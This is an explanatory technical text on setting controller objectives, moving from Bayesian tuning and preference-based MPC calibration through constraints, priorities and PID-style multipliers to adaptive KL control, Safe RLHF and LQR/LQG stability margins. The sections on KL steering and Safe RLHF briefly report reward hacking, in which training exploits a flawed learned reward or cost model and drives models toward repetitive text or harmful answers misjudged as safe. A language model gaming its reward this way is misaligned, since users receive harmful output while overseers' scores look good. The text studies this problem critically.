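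They chose each trial by Bayesian optimisation. This method fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the results so far. The model gives every untried setting a predicted score and an uncertainty, and the method uses both to pick the next setting. Their version, called Entropy Search, runs the trial expected to give the most information about where the best setting lies, even if that trial is likely to go badly. This suits a prototype that can drop its pole safely, but would be a poor choice for a walking robot that must not fall.

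The first search varied two design weights, one on the pole's angular velocity and one on the hand's velocity. After 20 trials, the measured cost had fallen by 32 percent, from 1.12 to 0.76, although the starting controller came from the best linear model available. The performance cost penalised angular velocity heavily, with a weight of 100, but the robot scored better on that cost when the cost used to design its controller almost ignored angular velocity. The best design weight for angular velocity was 0.5, the smallest value that the search allowed.

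The team then switched to a pole twice as long and kept the old model. The initial controller was unstable, but 20 trials produced one that balanced the pole well. A search over four weights improved on that result by another 32 percent in 46 trials, though the team had to restart it twice to adjust the search's own settings by hand.

In a review of 110 papers that used Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers on hardware, Stenger and colleagues found that the vast majority adjusted fewer than ten parameters. They warn that when the goal is hard to express as a formula, the method may only shift the work from tuning the controller to tuning the objective.

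### Language models as tuners

Some recent systems use language models to adjust the controller. In *AgenticControl* (2025), one language model acts as a critic. It reads measurements from running the controller, such as the rise time, and advises a second model to try a different region of settings or to refine the best one so far. *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes the general loop, in which one agent proposes a controller, a program tests it, and the results go into the next proposal.

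Other systems let people state the goal in words. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025) turns instructions such as "Reverse the car!" into weights and limits for a predictive controller. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model reasons about the traffic scene and the user's request, then sets six cost weights on an integer scale. The software divides each weight by the mean of the six, which preserves their relative importance. The planner samples many possible trajectories and favours low-cost ones exponentially, so the overall size of the weights also matters, much as the size of a reward matters relative to β.

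The outer criterion in such a system is what the passenger meant, which only the passenger can check. *Learning to Probe LLM-Generated Controllers Online with Conformally Regularized Data Sampling* (2026) uses an explicit score instead. For each task and stated preference, a conventional search tries different weights and scores the resulting behaviour. The best weights can then serve as training examples for a language model.

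### Calibration by pairwise comparison

An engineer who can't write down L may still be able to tell which of two results is better. Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020) built a tuning method on such judgements in *Preference-based MPC calibration*. An algorithm proposes controller settings, a simulation shows how the controlled machine behaves, and a person judges whether the result is better than, worse than or about as good as the best so far. The algorithm fits a smooth function of the settings that agrees with these answers as far as possible. To choose the next settings, it balances trying ones predicted to do well with trying ones far from those already tested.

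Zhu, the first author, made all the comparisons herself. Each of the two case studies used 50 simulated experiments, the first 10 at random settings, and therefore 49 comparisons. In the first study, a chemical reactor had to reach a new concentration within two days without excessive changes in cooling. Zhu tuned the controller's time step, prediction horizon and one weight. The team also wrote an explicit score and optimised it automatically, again with 50 experiments. The two controllers performed similarly, but the score had taken several rounds of trial and error to match Zhu's preferences, and those rounds are not counted in the 50 experiments.

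In the second case, a car had to overtake a slower one smoothly and at a safe distance. Zhu tuned five settings, two of them weights, and preferred the safer drive when her criteria conflicted. The resulting controller was satisfactory. This time the team had no automatic version to compare it with, because several attempts to find a suitable score had failed. The evidence is limited to one expert judging simulations of her own design problem, but the failed attempts support the claim that comparing results can be easier than specifying a score.

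Later work relaxes some of the method's limits. *C-GLISp* (2021) extends it to problems with unknown constraints, and *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026) combines comparisons with measurements. In *Human-in-the-loop*, Wang, Xu and Jones (2025) collect the comparisons during live operation. Their controller adds small random changes to its input, the user reports which of two consecutive moments they preferred, and the controller adjusts itself to that answer. They prove that it converges to the user's optimum without making the system unstable, under assumptions they describe as mild. Such methods are still rare on real machines. Only 3 of the 110 hardware papers in the survey by Stenger and colleagues used pairwise preferences.

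### How this differs from reward modelling

Reward models are also fitted to comparisons, but in the standard RLHF procedure raters make those comparisons before developers optimise the language model against the fitted reward. Zhu compared whole closed-loop drives by a controller that had already been optimised for the candidate settings. If the optimiser found a bad way to lower the cost, such as swerving, she saw the swerve and rejected the settings. In RLHF, raters don't compare the optimised model's responses unless the developers collect new judgements.

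Another difference is that Zhu and colleagues used 49 comparisons to choose three settings in one case and five in the other, not billions of parameters. The function their algorithm learns predicts how good a controller setting is but cannot score a new drive, whereas a reward model has to score responses that no rater has seen.

Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, come closer to reward modelling. They fit a cost for whole trajectories, using the Bradley-Terry model's logistic formula with the sign reversed, and give that cost to a predictive controller to minimise. They tested this on a simulated chain of three masses joined by springs, and the learned cost had 24 adjustable numbers. A hidden quadratic cost stood in for the human judge, so they could measure each controller by the judge's own standard. In the table,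 a relative cost of 1 is what a controller achieves when it uses the hidden weights.

| Weights in the controller | New comparisons predicted correctly | Average relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.6% | 1.83 |
| Fitted to 20 comparisons | 92.0% | 1.36 |
| Fitted to 60 comparisons | 94.8% | 1.11 |
| Fitted to 100 comparisons | 95.0% | 1.23 |
| Fitted to 400 comparisons | 99.4% | 1.04 |
| Fitted to 1,000 comparisons | 99.8% | 1.01 |

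The fitted weights did not necessarily resemble the hidden ones, even when they gave a controller that performed almost as well. Weights that predicted comparisons better also did not always give better control. Those fitted to 100 comparisons predicted slightly better than those fitted to 60, but gave a worse controller.

In a second test, the simulated judge instead preferred whichever trajectory settled sooner, and broke ties by the smaller peak force. Weights fitted to 20 comparisons predicted 90.6 percent of new choices, against 83.2 percent for random weights. Yet the controller with the fitted weights took a median of 16 time steps to settle, compared with 10 for the one with random weights. An engineer who checked only the prediction accuracy would have accepted the slower controller. Fitting the weights to 1,000 comparisons reduced the median to 8 steps.

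Random weights probably predicted so well because the trajectories started from different positions, and one that starts near the target tends to win under almost any weights. A follow-up, *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026), compares only trajectories with the same starting state, much as raters compare two responses to the same prompt. One of its two methods also selects which pairs to show the judge, favouring pairs whose ranking under the current cost is uncertain and that differ both from each other and from earlier pairs. In simulation, both methods needed fewer comparisons than random selection to match the judge's preferences.

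## Limits and priorities in place of fixed weights

A weighted sum lets a large enough gain in one term offset a loss in any other, whether the weights come from an engineer, a search algorithm or a set of comparisons. The weights set how large that gain must be. In the merging scene that Jain and colleagues simulated, the most successful weights penalized collisions less than the designers' true cost did, and nothing about a weighted sum rules that out. When designers don't want to trade an aim away for any gain elsewhere, they state it as a constraint, a limit that a solution must satisfy regardless of the other terms.

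The heating controller in the earlier example minimises the bill with a hard limit of 19°C. If each degree of warmth costs €0.40, a charge of €0.50 for every degree below 19 has the same effect as the limit, because letting the room cool by a degree saves €0.40 but adds €0.50 in charges. If the price of electricity then triples, a degree of warmth costs €1.20, so the controller with the €0.50 charge turns the heating off and the room falls to 12°C overnight. The occupants still want 19°C, but the charge is now lower than the cost of heating.

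### When no input satisfies every limit

A hard constraint is one that the optimiser may never violate. Suppose the unit-mass cart, whose motor can push or brake with at most 2 N, must not pass a mark 0.5 m ahead. At 1.4 m/s it needs 0.49 m to stop, but at 1.5 m/s it needs 0.56 m. If the cart is moving at 1.4 m/s, a gust that adds 0.1 m/s therefore makes the problem infeasible, which means no sequence of inputs satisfies every limit. The optimiser returns no solution, so the controller has no command to send when the cart should be braking hard.

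Engineers deal with this by deciding which limits can give way. Zeilinger, Morari and Jones (2014), in *Soft Constrained Model Predictive Control with Robust Stability Guarantees*, separate the physical limits of actuators and critical safety bounds from desired specifications, which a machine can often violate briefly without harm. To soften a limit, the engineer adds a slack variable ε, which measures the violation:

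position ≤ mark + ε, with ε ≥ 0

The cost function then includes a penalty on ε. The force limit remains a hard constraint because the motor can't produce more force. With a large enough penalty, the cart brakes at 2 N, passes the mark by about 6 cm and comes back.

An older approach drops the limits for the first part of the prediction and enforces them from the earliest moment the system can satisfy them. Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini point out in *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming* (2023) that this can allow large violations before then.

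Softening limits can invalidate the usual proof that a predictive controller is stable, which relies on showing that its optimal cost falls at every step. Zeilinger and colleagues explain that this can happen once every state limit is soft, partly because the penalties for slack may stop the cost from falling. They recover the guarantee by restricting how far the limit on the last predicted state can relax. But *On the Effect of Constraint Softening on the Stability and Performance* reports that hard limits on outputs can cause instability, and that engineers usually find the right degree of softening by trial and error.

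### Linear and quadratic penalties

The form of the penalty matters as much as its size. A linear penalty adds μ to the objective for each degree below 19°C, and a quadratic penalty adds ρ times the square of the shortfall. If heating the room by one degree costs c, the quadratic penalty leaves it c/(2ρ) degrees below 19°C.

| Treatment of the 19°C limit | Temperature when c = €0.40 | Temperature when c = €1.20 |
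|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 19°C | 19°C |
| Linear penalty, μ = 0.5 | 19°C | 12°C |
| Linear penalty, μ = 2 | 19°C | 19°C |
| Quadratic penalty, ρ = 0.5 | 18.6°C | 17.8°C |
| Quadratic penalty, ρ = 5 | 18.96°C | 18.88°C |

With a quadratic penalty, the temperature never quite reaches 19°C because the penalty's slope is zero at the limit. The first hundredth of a degree below the limit adds almost nothing to the penalty but saves money at the full rate, c. A linear penalty has slope μ from the start, so the temperature stays exactly at the limit if μ exceeds c.

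The threshold c is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the lowest achievable cost would fall if the limit were relaxed slightly. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* gives the general theorem that, for a problem with several limits, a linear penalty on their violations is exact if its coefficient exceeds the largest multiplier. Exact means that the constrained problem's solution also minimises the penalised cost, at least among nearby alternatives. Linear MPC with a quadratic cost is a convex problem, so a minimum among nearby alternatives is a minimum overall.

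The multipliers in MPC change with the state, just as the heating multiplier changed with the price. A single fixed coefficient therefore has to exceed the multipliers in every state from which the controller can satisfy the limits. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000) proposed a way to calculate a lower bound on that coefficient in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*. Falsone and colleagues say the calculation is computationally demanding, because it has to go through the combinations of limits that might bind at once.

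Falsone and colleagues also analysed states where the limits can't all hold. As the coefficient grows, the controller minimises the total violation first and uses whatever freedom remains to minimise the original cost. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* gives an example in which a large linear term may do harm, so an enormous coefficient isn't always a safe choice. Zeilinger and colleagues allow linear and quadratic penalties together, so the linear term can make the limit exact while the quadratic term gives the engineer another way to tune the violations.

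### Ranking aims instead of weighing them

Adding up the limit violations still combines unlike things, such as a slightly impure product and a slightly overfull tank. Engineers can rank the limits instead. Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues (2001) did this in *Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling* for a simulated refinery column that separates gasoline from diesel. They assumed that gasoline was worth more than diesel and ranked the product quality limits accordingly. They also ranked a high production rate above low energy use.

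The ordering is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. The controller first minimises violation of the top-ranked limit, then minimises violation of the next only among the solutions that do equally well on the first. For example, violations of 0.10, 0.01 and 10,000, listed in rank order, count as better than violations of 0.10, 0.011 and 0. The two tie on the first limit, and an improvement of 0.001 on the second outweighs any violation of the third.

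This example also shows the danger of ranking. If a controller can always improve its top-ranked aim a little, it will never act on the aims below it. A heating controller that ranks closeness to 21°C above the bill will spend any amount to remove the last hundredth of a degree. If the top-ranked aim is instead to stay between 19°C and 22°C, the controller can satisfy it completely and then look for the cheapest way to do so.

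Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2002), in *Designing model predictive controllers with prioritised constraints and objectives*, handle objectives in order of priority by solving a sequence of constrained problems, each with a single objective. The controller in *Prioritised objectives for model predictive control of building heating systems* (O'Dwyer, De Tommasi and colleagues, 2017) ranks comfort and energy in the same way, so it needs no weight between them. O'Dwyer and colleagues tested it in a simulation fitted to data from a real building.

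Vada and colleagues doubt that it is easy to choose penalty weights in the ordinary MPC cost that reproduce a strict ranking from every starting state. Their method also uses weights, but an algorithm computes them in advance so that they work in every state where the physical limits can hold. The controller first uses these weights in a separate calculation to find the smallest necessary violations, then minimises its usual cost.

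### A weight set by feedback

The right linear charge for the cold room was the price of a degree, €0.40 on one night and €1.20 on another. A controller can find this number without knowing the price if it raises the charge while the room is too cold and lowers it while the room is too warm. Call the adjustable charge λ. The optimiser gradually moves the temperature T in the direction that lowers cT + λ(19 − T), while λ accumulates the violation at a rate α:

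T′ = λ − c

λ′ = α(19 − T)

The system is at rest only when T = 19 and λ = c. If the price triples, the resting value of λ triples too. But differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives T″ = α(19 − T), which is the equation of motion for the frictionless cart on a spring with no damper. As long as λ stays positive, the temperature swings around 19°C forever.

The remedy is a second term that responds to the present violation, so that λ equals the accumulated part plus β(19 − T). The equation becomes

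T″ = α(19 − T) − βT′

and β is the missing damper. Control engineers call the accumulated part integral control and the immediate part proportional control. A third part, derivative control, responds to how fast the error is changing. Together they make up PID control, one of the most widely used methods in engineering.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, noticed that machine-learning researchers had been using pure integral control for their multipliers. They trained simulated robots in Safety Gym, where a robot earns reward by reaching goals and incurs a cost when it touches hazards, and the average cost per episode must stay below a limit. With integral control alone, the cost oscillated or overshot the limit in most of the environments. Adding a proportional term reduced most of the oscillation to the noise level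 while the robots kept earning high rewards. A much faster integral term also stopped the oscillation, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes, and the robots earned less. A derivative term prevented the overshoot by raising the multiplier while the cost was still climbing.

Unlike a weight, the limit has a concrete meaning, such as the number of hazard contacts allowed per episode, but someone must still tune the gains of the controller that sets the multiplier. The right gains depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times as large, the multiplier settles at a value ten times as large, and the same gains take longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues corrected this by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. Training then ran almost identically when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

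### Steering the KL divergence

Language-model developers had already built a controller of this kind for β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that training runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target for the KL and let β vary:

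e = (KL − target)/target, clipped to lie between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

With a target of 8, a measured KL of 8.8 raises β by 1 percent. Because of the clipping, a KL of 10 and a KL of 100 both raise it by 2 percent. At that rate, doubling β takes about 35 updates, so a sudden jump in the KL can't raise β quickly. Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller, but the corrections accumulate in the logarithm of β, so it behaves like the integral control that Stooke and colleagues describe. β also falls whenever the KL is below the target, so the method steers the KL towards the target from both sides.

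The KL suits this treatment because developers can estimate it from the probabilities that the two models assign to sampled text, without asking anyone for a judgement. They still can't be sure which target to choose or whether the controller will reach it. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes training with an adaptive β that still required a search over starting values between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers discarded runs that ended with a KL above 20, because in their experience such runs tended to exploit the reward with repetitive text. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a method that adjusts β separately for each training example.

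Constrained RLHF, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, sets a target for the reward instead. Raising the learned reward beyond a certain score, called the proxy point, makes the responses worse, so training aims for that score while keeping the model as close as possible to the reference model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version with one learned reward model. To find the proxy point, the researchers trained models without a KL penalty and compared the learned reward with scores from a "gold" model that stood in for true quality. The method therefore needs a trustworthy measure of quality before the target can be set.

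The researchers also changed how the method bounds its multiplier. The original passed the multiplier through a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, and the multiplier stayed high for too long after the reward had reached its target. Control engineers know a similar fault as integrator windup, in which an accumulated correction keeps growing after further growth has no effect, and then takes a long time to come back down. A standard fix is to stop the accumulation at the bound, and the researchers did much the same by clipping the multiplier at −1 and 1.

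### Safe RLHF

The best-known use of a multiplier in language-model training is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a method from Peking University in which raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal, but the refusal is less harmful. A rater who gives one overall preference has to settle that conflict alone. Raters agreed with one another 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

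Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model, which scores harm, on the harmlessness comparisons. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so they can't set a boundary between safe and unsafe responses. To make zero that boundary, the raters also labelled each response safe or unsafe, and the training pushed the cost of unsafe responses above zero and the cost of safe ones below it.

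The aim was to maximise the average reward while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible response, Dai and colleagues replaced it with a limit on the average:

average cost + d ≤ 0

The number d sets how strict the limit is. A multiplier λ sets the weight of the penalty on the average cost, and training alternates between updating the language model and updating λ.

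Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and wrote new adversarial prompts before the second and third rounds. Human raters judged 53.08 percent of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45 percent of the final model's. They also rated the final model more helpful.

Dai and colleagues compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one aim but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still rated the results below Safe RLHF's. This comparison doesn't show that a weight has to change during training. In principle, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value has the same optimum, and the best fixed weight may have been one they didn't try. Even so, adjusting the weight by feedback gave a better result in one run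 than the fixed weights did in seven.

Later researchers have concentrated on the method's training difficulties. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls Safe RLHF more complex and less stable than standard RLHF because it trains two scoring models and then adjusts the language model and the multiplier together. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the guarantees for multiplier methods apply to an average over the course of training, and that nobody can usefully average the parameters of a large model. It returns to a fixed linear penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit, the same form as the exact penalties in MPC. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multipliers but changes the updates, and proves that the final model converges, not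 only the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and sets the balance between reward and cost while the model generates a response.

### A limit on a learned score

A limit on the cart's position applies to a sensor measurement, but the limit in Safe RLHF applies to a network's estimate of harm, which is often wrong. On test data, the cost model's safe-or-unsafe labels matched the human labels 95.6 percent of the time in the first round but only about 85 percent in the second and third, when the model put roughly one response in seven on the wrong side of the limit.

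These errors also matter more in training than their frequency suggests. For a dangerous request, a full answer gets a higher helpfulness reward than a refusal, so the responses that score best on both models are harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. Training then pushes the language model towards those answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how strong optimisation can turn small flaws in a learned reward into systematic exploitation, and the same can happen with a learned cost. Dai and colleagues reduced the risk by collecting new prompts and labels in each round, and their figure of 2.45 percent comes from human judgements, not the cost model. But a multiplier responds only to the cost model's score, so it can't correct an error in that score.

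Limiting only the average cost is also a weakness, even with a perfect cost model. Suppose 98 out of 100 responses have a cost of −2 and the other two have a cost of 98. The average is zero, so the model meets the limit with d = 0 although two of its responses are extremely harmful. Raising d makes the limit stricter, but very safe responses can still offset dangerous ones. In MPC, by contrast, a limit applies to every predicted step, so staying well behind the mark for a minute doesn't allow a cart to cross it later.

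In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Chittepu and colleagues note that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model satisfies even the average limit, and propose a version that meets its limit with high probability. A 2026 successor called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which addresses rare severe responses more directly. Both methods still depend on the learned score. Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after the model responds, which can stop an individual harmful answer regardless of the average.

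## Testing a controller for properties its cost does not measure

Weights, limits and priorities change how an optimiser controls its model of a machine, but the real machine always differs from the model. A motor may deliver 10 percent more force than expected, a bearing may wear, or a computer may add a few milliseconds of delay. The quadratic cost is calculated only from the model's trajectories, so two controllers can have almost the same cost even if only one would still work after such changes. Engineers therefore measure tolerance to these changes separately.

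### Gain, phase and delay margins

Take a machine with one input and imagine cutting the wire between its controller and its actuator. An engineer feeds a sine wave of frequency ω into the actuator. The machine responds, the controller reacts to the response, and a sine wave of the same frequency comes back to the cut. The complex number L(jω), called the loop gain, gives the size and timing of this wave relative to the first, with the sign reversed. For the policy u = −Kx it is

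L(jω) = K(jωI − A)⁻¹B

where j is the square root of −1 and I is the identity matrix. If L equals −1 at some frequency, the returning wave exactly replaces the one that the engineer fed in. With the wire reconnected, the oscillation would sustain itself forever, so the system is on the edge of instability.

Stability margins measure how much the loop can change before it becomes unstable. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the actuator's effect can be multiplied without causing instability. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that the loop can tolerate. The delay margin expresses that lag as a time. A delay of τ seconds shifts a wave of frequency ω by ωτ radians, so the delay margin is usually the phase margin in radians divided by the frequency at which |L| = 1.

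The first controller tuned for the cart, with k₁ = 4 and k₂ = 3.46, has a phase margin of 72° and a delay margin of 0.35 s. In the model, it stays stable however strong the motor is. But if the loop has a 0.1 s delay, the cart becomes unstable once the motor delivers 4.3 times the expected force. Lehtomaki (1981), in *Practical Robustness Measures in Multivariable Control System Analysis*, explains that no physical system has an infinite gain margin, because the phase of its response is completely uncertain at high enough frequencies.

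### What LQR guarantees

LQR controllers have good gain and phase margins even though neither appears in the cost. The reason lies in the Riccati equation. Let v = (jωI − A)⁻¹B, which is the state's response to a sine wave of unit size, so that L = Kv. For a single input with weight r, adding and subtracting jωP in the Riccati equation gives

P(jωI − A) + (jωI − A)\*P + rKᵀK = Q

where the star means the conjugate transpose. Now multiply by v on the right and v\* on the left. Since PB = rKᵀ, the first two terms become r times L and its complex conjugate, and adding r to both sides completes a square:

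r|1 + L(jω)|² = r + v\*Qv

The last term is never negative, so

|1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency

Engineers call 1 + L the return difference, where L is the loop transfer function. In 1964, Kalman proved that |1 + L| ≥ 1 at every frequency when a continuous-time, single-input linear system uses the state feedback that minimizes a standard infinite-horizon quadratic cost. Engineers can also use this inequality to test whether a given stabilizing state-feedback controller is optimal for some cost of that kind.

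The inequality keeps L at least a distance of 1 from −1, the value at which the loop would sustain an oscillation. If the real actuator is m times as strong as the model assumes, a sustained oscillation requires L = −1/m. The inequality rules this out for every m above one half, because −1/m is then less than 1 away from −1. The actuator can therefore lose up to half its strength, or gain any amount, without making the system unstable. The loop also has a phase margin of at least 60°, meaning it tolerates 60° of extra lag. When |L| = 1, L and −1 both lie on a circle of radius 1, and points on that circle that are at least 1 apart are separated by at least 60°.

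The unstable system x′ = x + u, with its least-effort policy u = −2x, shows that these figures can't be improved. If the actuator delivers m times the commanded input, the motion is x′ = (1 − 2m)x, which decays only if m > 1/2. The loop's phase margin is exactly 60°.

However, the optimal controller is not always the most tolerant. In the MIT lecture notes, tripling the optimal gain for a magnetic-levitation rig, computed with a negligible state weight, raises the phase margin to slightly more than 80°. A simpler controller with a comparable peak command has a phase margin of less than 30°.

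LQR also does not guarantee a minimum delay margin. For the single integrator, the policy u = −kx has a phase margin of 90° for any positive k, but its delay margin is π/(2k), which is 0.79 s for k = 2 and 0.016 s for k = 100. Raising the weight on error raises k, so an engineer who keeps raising it will eventually get a controller that a slow computer can destabilise, even though the phase margin is still 90°.

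### An unsuitable input weight

With several inputs, the guarantee applies to all of them at once, so every actuator can lose up to half its strength at the same time. But it requires a diagonal input weight R. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, construct a counterexample for other choices of R. One instance of it is the system

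x₁′ = x₁ + u₁ + 100u₂

x₂′ = x₂ + u₂

with Q equal to the identity matrix. Let R have diagonal entries of 0.2 and 1,973.5 and off-diagonal entries of 19.87. The optimal policy is then

u₁ = 96x₁ + 399x₂

u₂ = −x₁ − 4x₂

In the model, every motion decays at a rate of at least 2 per second. But the two inputs have large, opposite effects on x₁. The second contributes −100x₁ − 400x₂, and the first cancels most of it. If the second actuator is 6 percent weaker than expected, or 9 percent stronger, the cancellation fails and the system is unstable. Replacing 100 by 1,000 and recomputing R by the same formula shrinks the tolerance to less than 1 percent. This R puts almost no penalty on the cancelling combination of inputs, so the optimiser uses it heavily.

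The inequality still holds for this controller, but it applies to errors in mixtures of the two signals inside the controller, whereas real errors occur in each actuator separately. Lehtomaki recommends making R a multiple of the identity matrix in the coordinates where the engineer wants the margins.

Testing one actuator at a time can miss instability caused by coupling between actuators. In another example from Lehtomaki and colleagues, the system is x₁′ = −x₁ + u₁ + 50u₂ and x₂′ = −x₂ + u₂, with the policy u₁ = −x₁ and u₂ = −x₂. Either actuator alone can become any number of times stronger without making the system unstable. But if more than 8 percent of u₁ leaks into the second equation, the system is unstable. The US military specification of the time called for varying one feedback path at a time, with all the others at their normal values. Lehtomaki and colleagues object that a change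 in an aircraft's speed or altitude alters the effect of all its control surfaces at once.

### Doyle's counterexample

The LQR guarantee also assumes that the controller measures the whole state. When it can't, engineers usually add a Kalman filter, which estimates the state with the smallest mean squared error for given noise intensities. Combining this filter with an LQR gain gives linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control.

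By 1975, LQG had failed in some realistic trials. *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997) recounts a classified study for the Trident submarine, in which an LQG controller made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C fighter ended by recommending "common sense pragmatic techniques" to modify designs based on pure theory. Rosenbrock and McMorran had warned in 1971 that the theory ignored the need for adequate margins when several loop gains change together.

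Researchers then proved the LQR guarantee for several inputs, which left open whether LQG had any guarantee of its own. In 1978 John Doyle settled the question with an example that has two states:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + noise

Here y is the only measurement, w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and the measurement noise has intensity 1. The cost penalises q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The number m is the actuator's real strength, which the designer assumes to be 1. The optimal controller multiplies the sum of the two estimated states by −f, and the filter corrects both estimates with the same gain d, where

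f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

The system can be stable only if both of these expressions are positive:

1 + (1 − m)fd

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)fd

The first expression requires m to be less than 1 + 1/(fd). Since f and d are always greater than 4, an actuator 6.25 percent too strong makes the system unstable for every choice of q and σ. The second expression implies that an actuator 12.5 percent too weak also makes it unstable. So the system can be stable only for m between 0.875 and 1.0625. With q = σ = 1, the stable range is 0.92 to 1.056. If the controller could measure both states, the same cost would give a range from 0.47 to infinity.

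Raising q or σ makes fd larger and pushes the upper limit towards 1, so some choices of cost and noise leave almost no tolerance for a stronger actuator. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a discrete-time version of the example. Its controller achieves the lowest possible cost but tolerates only a gain between 0.9802 and 1.0007 and a phase error of 0.07°. A controller found by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning, would be just as fragile if the search reached the same minimum.

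### Gaining robustness from a false noise model

Doyle's disturbance is unusual because it pushes both states equally. Suppose it enters only the second equation, next to the actuator. The filter then has two different gains, a for the first state and b for the second, and the upper limit on m becomes

1 + (1 + b − a)/(af)

In Doyle's version, a and b are always equal, so larger filter gains only lower this limit. Here b grows roughly as a²/2 when σ is large, so the limit eventually rises without bound. The engineer can therefore raise the limit by designing the filter for a σ much larger than the true one. The table shows the result for q = 1 when the true σ is 1.

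| σ assumed in the filter | Lowest tolerated gain | Highest tolerated gain | Tolerated extra lag | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.91 | 1.08 | 9° | 427 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 1.35 | 18° | 985 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.52 | 6.05 | 51° | 239,000 |
| No filter, both states measured | 0.47 | No limit | 62° | 4.2 |

A filter designed for a large disturbance at the actuator relies less on its prediction of what each command will do and more on the measurements, so it works better when the actuator is stronger or weaker than expected. It also passes more measurement noise to the actuator, which is why the average cost rises so steeply. When the model is exactly right, the last filter in the table has an average cost 560 times that of the optimal one. Even the first step, from 1 to 100, more than doubles the cost for a modest gain in tolerance.

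In the general form of loop transfer recovery that Lehtomaki and colleagues describe, the engineer adds more and more fictitious noise at the actuators, and the margins approach those of LQR. *A generalization of the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Loop Transfer Recovery procedure (LQG/LTR)* calls the method a heuristic remedy and credits Huibert Kwakernaak with first proposing it. The lecture notes *LQG/Loop Transfer Recovery (LTR)* state that it is not a conventional optimal control problem. The engineer adjusts the noise intensities to shape the loop, so they no longer describe any real noise.

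Loop transfer recovery does not work for every machine. The usual guarantee excludes systems that first respond in the wrong direction, as an aeroplane does when it sinks briefly after the pilot raises the nose. The method recovers the stability margins at either the actuators or the sensors, but not necessarily at both.

### Whether sensible weights avoid the problem

Reports of vanishing margins are uncommon, even though many predictive controllers now combine a quadratic cost with an estimator. Engineers who choose reasonable weights may still meet the problem. The first row of the table uses an ordinary disturbance, the correct noise intensities and equal weights, and still allows only 8 percent of extra gain. The machine in that example is unstable without control, but *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* notes that poor margins can also occur in stable systems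 that respond in the right direction from the start. Lehtomaki and colleagues cite a published LQG design with a phase margin below 10°, and warn that such controllers can look quite reasonable in simulations of their response over time.

However, some LQG controllers have better margins than LQR with the full state, according to Lehtomaki and colleagues. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that each LQG controller tolerates some model error, though how much depends on the system. This is compatible with Doyle's result, which rules out only a single margin that holds for every system. Neither result shows how often sensible weights lead to poor margins in practice, so it is safest to compute the margins of each design. Many stability proofs for predictive controllers assume that the controller measures the full state, and those proofs don't replace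 this check.

A controller can have good margins without being designed from a cost function. A PID controller tuned for Doyle's system by a standard rule remains stable if the actuator's strength falls by almost two-thirds or rises by any amount, and it tolerates 46° of extra phase lag.

### How an aircraft controller is accepted

Manufacturers must show the authorities that a flight controller is safe before the aircraft flies. Selier, Fielding and colleagues (2004) describe five stages in *New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, a report from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, BAE Systems, EADS and Airbus. Engineers first design and simulate the controller at their desks. Pilots then fly it in a simulator, and engineers test it on an "iron bird", a ground rig that includes real aircraft hardware. The fourth stage is formal clearance, in which the manufacturer uses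 the results of the first three stages to show that the controller meets every criterion, and the fifth is flight testing.

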